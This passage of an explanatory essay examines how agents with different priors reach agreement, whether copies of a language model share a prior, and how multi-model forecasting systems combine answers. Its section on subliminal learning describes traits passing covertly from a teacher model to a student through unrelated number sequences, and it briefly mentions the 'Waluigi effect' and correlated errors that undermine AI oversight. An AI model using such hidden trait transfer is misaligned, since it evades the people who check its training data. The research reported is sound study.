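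Hanson's own argument does try to give her a reason. He imagines that each agent can step back and consider how nature assigned everyone's priors. Its beliefs from this standpoint are its *pre-prior*, $q_i$. Hanson calls the agent *pre-rational* if its actual prior is what it would get by updating the pre-prior on the news of which priors everyone received:

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

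The condition requires only that each agent's own beliefs be consistent with one another. Pre-priors can differ between agents, so the condition doesn't assume that agents agree from the start.

Suppose two astronomers, Ursula and Viktor, have the same data, but Ursula's prior gives an infinite universe a probability of 0.8 and Viktor's gives it 0.2. Suppose Ursula also thinks their priors were just as likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. Then who got which prior is no evidence about the universe's size, so her pre-prior must give an infinite universe the same probability under either assignment. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 0.8 under the actual assignment and 0.2 under the swapped one. To meet that requirement, she has to give up either her prior or her belief that the swap was equally likely.

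To keep her prior, Ursula must believe that it tracks the truth and that Viktor's doesn't, except where his follows hers. That is hard to believe if the difference comes from genes. Whether a child inherits a gene for optimism doesn't depend on whether optimism is more appropriate, and a sibling had the same chance of inheriting it. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives the example of an AI whose designer was drunk when he set its "optimism" parameter, which could be anything from −100 to +100. If the setting has nothing to do with how dangerous the world is, a pre-rational AI can't let the setting affect its forecasts.

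Ursula arguably can't judge where her prior came from without using beliefs that depend on it, but Hanson allows for this by letting the condition take background knowledge, such as the rules of genetics, as given. More seriously, the argument doesn't determine which prior Ursula and Viktor should adopt instead. They may both accept that their priors came from a lottery and still disagree about what they would have believed without it. If each thinks their own prior had the better origin, both can be pre-rational and keep disagreeing.

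### Agreement without a common prior

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) drops the assumption of a common prior, because we can't expect an AI to share one with every person it works with. In the paper's model, $N$ agents, some human and some AI, want to agree on $M$ quantities, one for each task. Each task has at most $D$ possible states.

The agents first exchange messages about their current expectations, and each message may rule out some states for the listeners. After every round, they check whether a single distribution could have produced everyone's current beliefs, given what each has learned. Once they find one, they adopt it as their common prior and use Aaronson's method to reach approximate agreement.

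Evidence can make a single prior fit both members even when their original priors differed. Suppose Amy looks out of the window tomorrow before Bob gets up. She is then certain whether it is raining, while his probability of rain is still 0.7. A prior of 0.7 fits them both, since anyone who started with 0.7 and looked out of the window would have Amy's beliefs. Her old 0.3 no longer matters, and when she tells Bob what she saw, they agree.

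Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of order

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

The first term covers reaching a common prior, and the second covers agreeing once the agents have one. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the first term and multiplies the second by 8. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. Unlike Aaronson's bound, this one also grows with the number of states. A task that depends on 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states, so the first term alone could make agreement impractical. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, Nayebi finds that the resources needed to agree can grow exponentially.

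He also proves that for some tasks, every method needs at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. But the agents in that proof have a common prior, so the result measures how much communication is needed to share private information and isn't evidence that different priors make agreement slower.

The upper bound has a more serious problem. Its proof assumes that agents who still disagree will always learn something from each other's messages. This is true if they have a common prior, but it fails for Amy and Bob tonight. Neither has any private information, so they learn nothing about the weather from hearing "0.3" and "0.7", and no single prior could have produced both numbers. They could exchange messages forever without getting closer to agreement. In general, if two states remain that none of the agents can tell apart, a common prior exists only if they all give those states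 the same relative odds. So Nayebi's method works when the agents' combined information is rich enough to make their original priors irrelevant, but may not work otherwise.

### What survives full disclosure

If Nina and Owen start from the same prior and run separate tests on a turbine blade, any difference between their probabilities will disappear once they share the results. A composite that represented them by a set of probabilities would include a disagreement they could resolve in a short conversation.

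For Aumann's theorem to apply to members who tell each other their probabilities, they must be honest and trust each other. Members who want different things may have reasons to mislead, like the principals who could get a better deal from the cake-dividing robot by pretending to be undecided. Their composite may then stay imprecise even though its members have all the information they need to agree.

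If Amy and Bob have instead studied the same charts and know each other's reasons, neither has anything left to disclose. Their credal set still contains 0.3 and 0.7 unless one of them changes their prior, perhaps because of an argument like Hanson's. But new evidence can make their disagreement matter less. If both agree that a satellite image is 100 times as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't, Amy's probability rises to 97.7% and Bob's to 99.6%. Bob's odds are still more than five times Amy's, but they now disagree only about bets priced between those two figures.

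That works only if they agree about what the evidence means, which also depends on their priors. If Amy thinks a falling barometer is a sign of rain and Bob thinks this barometer falls mostly on dry days, the same reading will raise Amy's probability of rain and lower Bob's. And if no more evidence on a question ever arrives, their probabilities will stay as far apart as they were when the conversation ended.

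## Do copies of one AI model share a prior?

A language model seems to have a clearer starting point than Amy and Bob. Its developers train it, save it, and can then run thousands of identical copies in different conversations. If these copies share a prior, they resemble Pia and Quentin, who knew different things about the hidden coin and came to agree by talking. A single Bayesian could then represent the copies even if they worked for users with different goals. The impossibility theorems usually rule this out when both goals and priors differ.

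### What a language model's prior could be

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each way a given text might continue. These probabilities depend on its *weights*, the numbers that developers adjust during training. If we call the weights the prior, identical copies share a prior by definition, but it is a prior about text. For example, a model can give the word "dragon" a high probability in a fairy tale while giving zero probability to the claim that dragons exist.

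We could also include the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) treats a model as an "implicit world prior" that depends on the prompt. For example, the model assigns a probability to each of several destinations when given an airport and a description of a traveller.

A system prompt can act like information or like a change of prior. If it mentions that the user is a nurse, the copy has learned a fact. An instruction to be optimistic is not evidence about the weather, so a copy that responds by giving sunshine a higher probability has in effect changed its prior. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations closely approximates the effect of a system prompt. That seems closer to changing a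 prior than to learning a fact, although facts in a prompt must also affect the model through its activations.

Below, a copy's "prior" means the probability it states before it is shown the evidence in question, which is the closest equivalent to Amy's 0.3. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests how well such a stated probability reflects the model's other behavior. It infers a model's belief from many of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. For the best models it retains over 90%, and for weak models much less.

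### Asking identical copies separately

Copies of a model that share the same weights but have had different conversations look like Bayesians with a common prior and different information. This description fits only if their answers before seeing evidence come from one probability distribution and they update roughly by Bayes' rule.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about related future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They checked whether the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes added up to 1, whether the models rated broader events at least as likely as narrower ones, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. For almost every model and rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios when they asked each question in a separate chat. When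 they asked the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

Separate chats count here as separate copies, so the copies' answers often don't fit any single distribution. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that all the chats can use. Within one chat, a model has access to its earlier answers and can make the next one fit them, so consistency there doesn't show that it had coherent beliefs before the first question.

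Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the size of the problem in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns on a stock and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next return was to fall in various ranges. In one particularly bad case, a model gave 0.4000 to a range just below zero, 0.3833 to a range just above it, and 0.8167 to the two combined. Suppose these probabilities are the prices in pounds of tickets that pay £1 if the return falls in the range. Someone who bought a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would pay 26.1p, receive 27.2p and keep about 1.1p whatever the return.

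The average guaranteed profit per £1 staked ranged from 0.2p for GPT-OSS-120B to 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. So copies of GPT-OSS-120B approximately share one set of probabilities about these simple events, but copies of Mistral Small do not. Even GPT-OSS-120B's answers were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

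A model's answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded an annotation prompt without changing its meaning. Restructuring the clauses shifted the model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points. Substituting synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which could easily have been chance. If forecasts are as sensitive to wording as annotations, two copies could seem to have different priors only because their users phrased a question differently.

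Copies that receive the same text can also give different answers, because a model usually chooses its words at random according to their probabilities. This randomness may explain some of the incoherence Andrews and Sarkar found, since they asked 14 of the models each question only once. Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise but doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording.

### How copies respond to evidence

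Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, gave models sentences such as "My favourite author is…", which could be completed with Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They added evidence, such as a stated preference for social observers, and compared the change in each model's odds with the change that Bayes' theorem implied from the model's own probabilities. The two changes correlated more strongly in larger models, with the correlation reaching 0.74.

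However, all the models that Imran and colleagues tested moved too little. Even the largest version of Qwen 2.5 they tested moved its log-odds only about 0.48 times as far as it should have. At that rate, evidence that should raise a probability from 50% to 94% would raise it only to 79%. They tested only fairly small models that developers hadn't yet trained to act as assistants.

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models in invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. Each prompt stated a prior and gave enough detail to work out the correct probabilities after every result. Without extended reasoning, all five models gave probabilities far from the correct ones after a few experiments. The three models that supported extended reasoning came very close when they used it. In a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only when it could write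 and run code.

These models took their prior from the prompt, so their success doesn't show that copies have a common prior of their own. It does suggest that copies, or even models from different developers, could be given one if they started from the same written probabilities and updated them carefully. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs that carries over between conversations. Such a record is practical for eight proteins, but nobody could list probabilities for everything two AI agents might disagree about.

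### A direct test

No published study appears to have tested directly whether copies of a model share a prior. Coordination games in which the other player may be a copy, such as those in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), do not test this, because players with different priors can still match each other's choices by picking an obvious answer.

A direct test could use the fact that a Bayesian expects new evidence, on average, to leave its probability unchanged. Suppose a fresh copy is 90% sure that a turbine blade is cracked. It also thinks a scan comes back positive for 80% of cracked blades and 20% of sound ones, so the overall chance of a positive result is 74%. Researchers then show a positive result to some copies and a negative result to others.

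| | After a positive result | After a negative result | Average, weighted by 74% and 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that follow Bayes' rule | 97.3% | 69.2% | 90.0% |
| Copies that move their log-odds half as far | 94.7% | 81.8% | 91.4% |

No single prior could produce both the fresh copy's answers and those in the bottom row. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a similar condition to one model's successive predictions, using probabilities computed directly from the network's outputs. A test across copies would need many questions and several phrasings of each, because wording could easily change an answer by more than the 1.4 points in this example.

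### Copies with different further training

Companies often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own data. If that data consisted of true observations and the training worked like Bayes' rule, two copies fine-tuned on different data would still share the original model's prior. But developers also fine-tune models to change their tone or tastes, and this can alter a copy's forecasts without giving it any evidence about the world. Such copies would have priors that differ for reasons unrelated to the truth, as in the situation Hanson described, though their developers might have good records of what caused the difference.

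Fine-tuning can also pass a trait from one model to another through data with no apparent connection to that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues first ran in 2025. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on its replies, and ask the student about animals. The student's answers sometimes favor cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect has appeared in several models, including GPT-4o and a small version of Qwen.

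Cloud and colleagues found that this *subliminal learning* worked only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network. The teacher's trait changes which numbers it produces in an arbitrary way, and only a student with the same internal structures can recover the trait from that change. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which studied models without chat training, reports transfer between models that didn't share initial weights, training data, size or architecture. A shared base model may therefore make transfer more reliable without being necessary.

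In subliminal learning, a student model is trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers, say, cats, and the student's attitude to cats moves toward the teacher's. This isn't evidence of a common prior, because their attitudes differed before the training. A Bayesian who read the numbers would learn nothing about cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that earlier experiments don't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal the teacher prefers. But if developers train copies on one another's output, the copies could come to agree without being given a reason to.

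### Models from different developers

Models with different weights may still resemble one another, because developers train them on overlapping data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

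Random choice is a low baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was attractive. Two people who had never met might choose that option too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the models' probabilities as well as their answers. Their measure of similarity is

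$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{obs}$ is how often two models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, and $c_{exp}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Among 130 models, more capable ones were more similar, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. But the measure doesn't test whether two models have the same probabilities. Two copies that gave 50% to each answer on every yes-or-no question would score 0, like unrelated models, although their probabilities were identical.

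Forecasts would be better evidence about priors than answers to exam questions, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on forecasting by language models has focused on accuracy rather than on whether the models make the same errors.

Different models can also respond alike to the same information. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to settle on a shared convention. When models from Anthropic and OpenAI were shown 240 of the same histories as the Gemini agents, they made the same choice as Gemini about 95% and 94% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models may have similar beliefs, or they may just follow a simple rule such as copying the most common choice so far.

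Open-ended writing gives weaker evidence. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that responses to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas.

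Some convergence remains after this correction. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have used that comparison since antiquity, and neither team had a usable sample of human answers for comparison. Models that choose the same metaphor can also still make different forecasts, for example about tomorrow's weather.

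### When copies agree

Given both Nina's and Owen's tests, the turbine blade was 94% likely to be cracked if the tests were independent, but only 80% likely if both engineers had read the same report. Two copies of a model that examine the same photograph may fall in between. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time, the chance of a crack was 50% beforehand, and the second copy repeats the first copy's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently. If both report a crack, the probability that there is one is 86%.

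For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points to a standard correction from survey statistics. If the errors of $n$ equally reliable estimates all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the estimates are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

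If two copies really had a common prior and had seen the same photograph, we should expect them to agree whether or not the blade was cracked. A manager who wants more than one opinion would do better to give each copy different evidence, such as a photograph and an ultrasound scan, and have them report what they saw as well as their conclusions.

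## How do AI systems made of several models settle disagreement today?

Many AI systems send the same question to several language models, or to one model several times, and get conflicting answers. Most then average the answers, take the median or hold a vote. Some have the models debate first, or let another model decide. Forecasting systems provide the clearest evidence of how well these methods work, because their models give probabilities that can later be checked against what happened.

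### Ten forecasts, one number

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve language models by taking the median of their forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that, on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament, the result was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The median discards almost all information about how much the models disagree. It is 60% if all twelve models answer 60%, and also if five answer 10%, two answer 60% and five answer 95%.

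*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents each search the news and state a probability. A supervising model reads their reasoning, lists the points on which they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. The supervisor's new forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor has high confidence in the change. Because language models tend to hedge, the system then multiplies the log-odds of the resulting forecast by √3, which moves the probability away from 1/2.

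Alur and colleagues compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 questions. The scores are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervising model picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervising model reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervising model searches on the disagreements | 0.1125 |
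| Full system, with forecasts moved away from 1/2 | 0.1076 |

A supervising model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than a plain average of them, because it gave outliers too much weight. It helped only when it could look things up. The median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.1110. The test used past questions, so later information could leak into the searches, but Alur and colleagues estimate that this affected about 1.65% of search results and barely changed the scores.

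Disagreement therefore influences what this system looks up, but the final number doesn't show how much disagreement remains. If the supervising model finds nothing new, the system reports 81% whether all ten agents estimate 70% or five estimate 50% and five estimate 90%.

That may be reasonable if the disagreement is mostly noise. Alur and colleagues attribute it to agents missing a key piece of information, relying too heavily on a wrong base rate, or producing random variation. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment in which the share of cases with a large disagreement for a supervising model to resolve fell from 21% to 6% when agents searched repeatedly instead of once. Many of these agents therefore seem to have disagreed because they had found different evidence, as Nina and Owen did when they ran separate tests.

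### The 2026 tournaments

Metaculus ran a tournament for forecasting bots from January to April 2026, with 173 entrants and 297 scored questions. It combined the top bots' forecasts and compared them with those of ten professional forecasters on 99 of the questions. The bot team scored −1.25, where 0 would mean the two teams were equally accurate. The difference was well within the range of chance. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots were added.

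Forecasting bots commonly combine forecasts, but it isn't clear how much this helps a bot that is already good. The Metaculus review found that 86% of prizewinners in the autumn 2025 tournament combined forecasts. Metaculus' spring 2026 survey, *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, found that bots that combined forecasts scored slightly lower on average than those that didn't, but the difference among 41 bots could easily have been chance.

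For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prizewinning forecasting bots. One bot made 54 predictions per question by having six models generate low, middle and high scenarios and then three variants of each. Another weighted eight forecasts by the models' stated confidence. That confidence was nearly always between 50 and 80, so the builder subtracted a constant to make the weights differ more. Both bots were among the less competitive in the group, while another builder did reasonably well with a single model. Whenever its candidate forecasts conflicted, one of the better bots looked for facts that would settle the matter.

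Which models a system combines may matter more than how many. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone but the hardest member of the best ensemble to replace, because its errors had little in common with the others'. Combining models can also give worse forecasts than using the best one alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found this for every ensemble in a tournament on the success of new ventures, where the best single model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. To benefit from this, however, a user would have had to know in advance which model would be best.

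### Voting and debate

On September 5th 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some of the best systems have models from different companies investigate parts of a question and then debate the answer.

Debate looks less useful when the debaters are copies of one small model. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a model questions from seven standard tests in arithmetic, medicine and other subjects. In the debates, each copy saw other copies' answers and could revise its own over two to five rounds. The copies then voted. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72% correct, the best form of debate 74%, and a vote without debate 77%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

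Choi and colleagues explain this by modelling an agent's belief as an urn of balls. If the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, the agent gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round, the agent adds a ball for every answer it sees, including its own. If five agents start with this same urn, each will on average see three right answers and two wrong ones, so six of its ten balls will be for the right answer, which is still 60%. An agent might see five right answers and move to 80%, or only one and fall to 40%, but the average doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. The agent's belief follows one only if its belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to.

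Voting helps because independent errors tend to be outvoted. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. After one round of debate in the urn model, the majority is right only 67% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but they are more likely to be wrong together because they have all seen the same answers.

The model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, and that no agent has evidence the others lack. Debate can improve beliefs when members have different evidence to share. For example, if Owen thinks there is a 50% chance that a turbine blade is cracked, and Nina tells him the result of a test that is right 90% of the time, he will then give the truth a probability of 90% in nine cases out of ten and 10% in the other, an average of 82%.

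Choi and colleagues did find cases where debate beat voting. When they told the copies to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, the best debate got 84% of medical questions right and a vote got 82%. Making copies adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time also raised the average score of one form of debate from 73% to 76%, still slightly below that of a simple vote.

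A vote discards the spread even more thoroughly than an average, since a 3–2 majority and a unanimous one lead to the same answer.

### One answer without one prior

Competition rules explain much of this. Metaculus accepts only one probability for a yes-or-no question, so a bot whose parts give probabilities from 50% to 90% can't report that range. It can skip the question, but Metaculus ranks bots by total score to encourage them to answer more questions.

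An averaged forecast can still show the spread between models when the answer is a number. One question in the spring tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and bots had to submit a whole probability distribution. Suppose one model's forecast has a mean of 300,000 and another's has a mean of 400,000, each with a standard deviation of 10,000. Averaging the two distributions produces one with two peaks and a standard deviation of about 51,000. A reader can see that this forecast is very uncertain, but can't tell whether two models disagreed or one model gave weight to two scenarios.

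A system can also give one answer to every question without having one prior. Suppose three models forecast an election with three candidates.

| | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate | First or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Model 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

The medians for the candidates add up to 90%. Metaculus rescales medians on multiple-choice questions, which would give each candidate 33%. The first two would then have a combined chance of 67%, but the median on a separate question about whether either of them will win is 70%.

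Moving forecasts away from 1/2 can open a larger gap. Multiplying log-odds by √3 turns a probability of 1/3 into 23%. If a system did this in separate questions about three equally likely candidates, its probabilities would add up to only 69%. Someone could buy a ticket on each candidate at those prices, each paying £1 if that candidate wins, and make a certain profit of 31p. A system that trades on its forecasts therefore has a reason to close such gaps. A tournament that scores each question separately rewards the system for giving one good number per question, but creates much less pressure to close the gaps between them.

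The models in these systems also share the goal of an accurate answer, so they resemble Amy and Bob when the two share a purse. Accuracy scores can't determine how to serve principals like Alice and Bob, who may both prefer an agent that acts on two incompatible forecasts.

### Subagents inside a network

A single neural network might also contain parts that count as agents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) models this idea mathematically, and is related to Ngo's proposal about coalitions. Each subagent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, such as possible next words, and the network's distribution $P$ is a logarithmic pool of the subagents' distributions. This fits how language models work, because they compute a score for each possible word, exponentiate the scores and rescale the results to sum to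 one. If several parts contribute to the scores, adding their contributions amounts to multiplying their probabilities.

Lee and colleagues define a subagent's welfare from an outcome $o$ as $\log P_i(o)$, since developers train language models to give actual text a high log-probability. They then compare the subagent's expected welfare when outcomes follow the pool with its expected welfare when they follow its own distribution. The difference is the *welfare gap*:

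$$\Delta_i = E_P[\log P_i] - E_{P_i}[\log P_i] = H(P_i) - H(P) - KL(P\,\|\,P_i)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and $KL$ measures how far the pool is from the subagent's distribution. A subagent benefits if the pool is more concentrated than its own distribution by enough to make up for the distance between them.

Two subagents with equal weights and three possible outcomes show how both can benefit:

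| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Welfare gap for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | |
| Subagent 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 | +0.016 |
| Linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.042 |

For the logarithmic pool, the formula gives 0.375 − 0.339 − 0.020 = 0.016. Both subagents gain because the pool gives the third outcome, which both consider very likely, an even higher probability. The same effect raised the probability of a dry day above the 1/2 that Rodrigo and Stefan agreed on, which looked like a flaw in a forecast. But by this measure, Rodrigo and Stefan would each lose about 0.047 because they disagree too much about the other outcomes.

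With only two outcomes, the subagents can't all gain. If a subagent gives the first outcome probability $x$ and the pool gives it $p$, the welfare gap is

$$\Delta = (p - x)\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

A subagent whose probability $x$ for the first outcome is above 1/2 gains only if the pool's probability is higher than $x$, and one with $x$ below 1/2 gains only if the pool's probability is lower. But the pool's probability always lies between those of the two subagents. If they give the first outcome 0.6 and 0.8, the second subagent loses. If they give it 0.3 and 0.8, both lose.

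A linear pool can't benefit every subagent, however many outcomes there are. Drawing an outcome from the pool is equivalent to choosing a subagent at random and drawing the outcome from that subagent's distribution. When another subagent is chosen, a subagent's expected welfare is at most what the chosen one gets alone, because no distribution has a higher expected log score than the one that generates the outcomes. Each subagent's overall expected welfare is therefore at most the average of what the subagents get alone, so the one that does best alone can't gain.

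These results don't get around the impossibility theorems, which are about members like Dick and Jane, whose beliefs are separate from their values. In Lee and colleagues' model, the same object represents both belief and preference, so a subagent that considers an outcome likely also wants it. It can't dread something it expects, and two subagents can't want the same thing while disagreeing about how likely it is.

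The welfare gap is also weak evidence that subagents have a reason to combine, because a subagent's own distribution isn't the best one for it by this measure. In the example, each subagent would gain 0.27 without a partner if the third outcome were certain, far more than the 0.016 it gains from the pool.

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", a reported tendency for models trained to be helpful to become easier to prompt into the opposite behaviour. If training gives more weight to a helpful persona but has to keep the network's overall distribution almost unchanged, an opposing persona must gain weight unless other personas that favour helpful outcomes lose it. The theorem doesn't apply if training is allowed to change the overall distribution enough.

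A network's single distribution also doesn't show that subagents inside it have resolved a disagreement, because the last step of the computation always produces one distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, so the same network is consistent with countless different sets of subagents.
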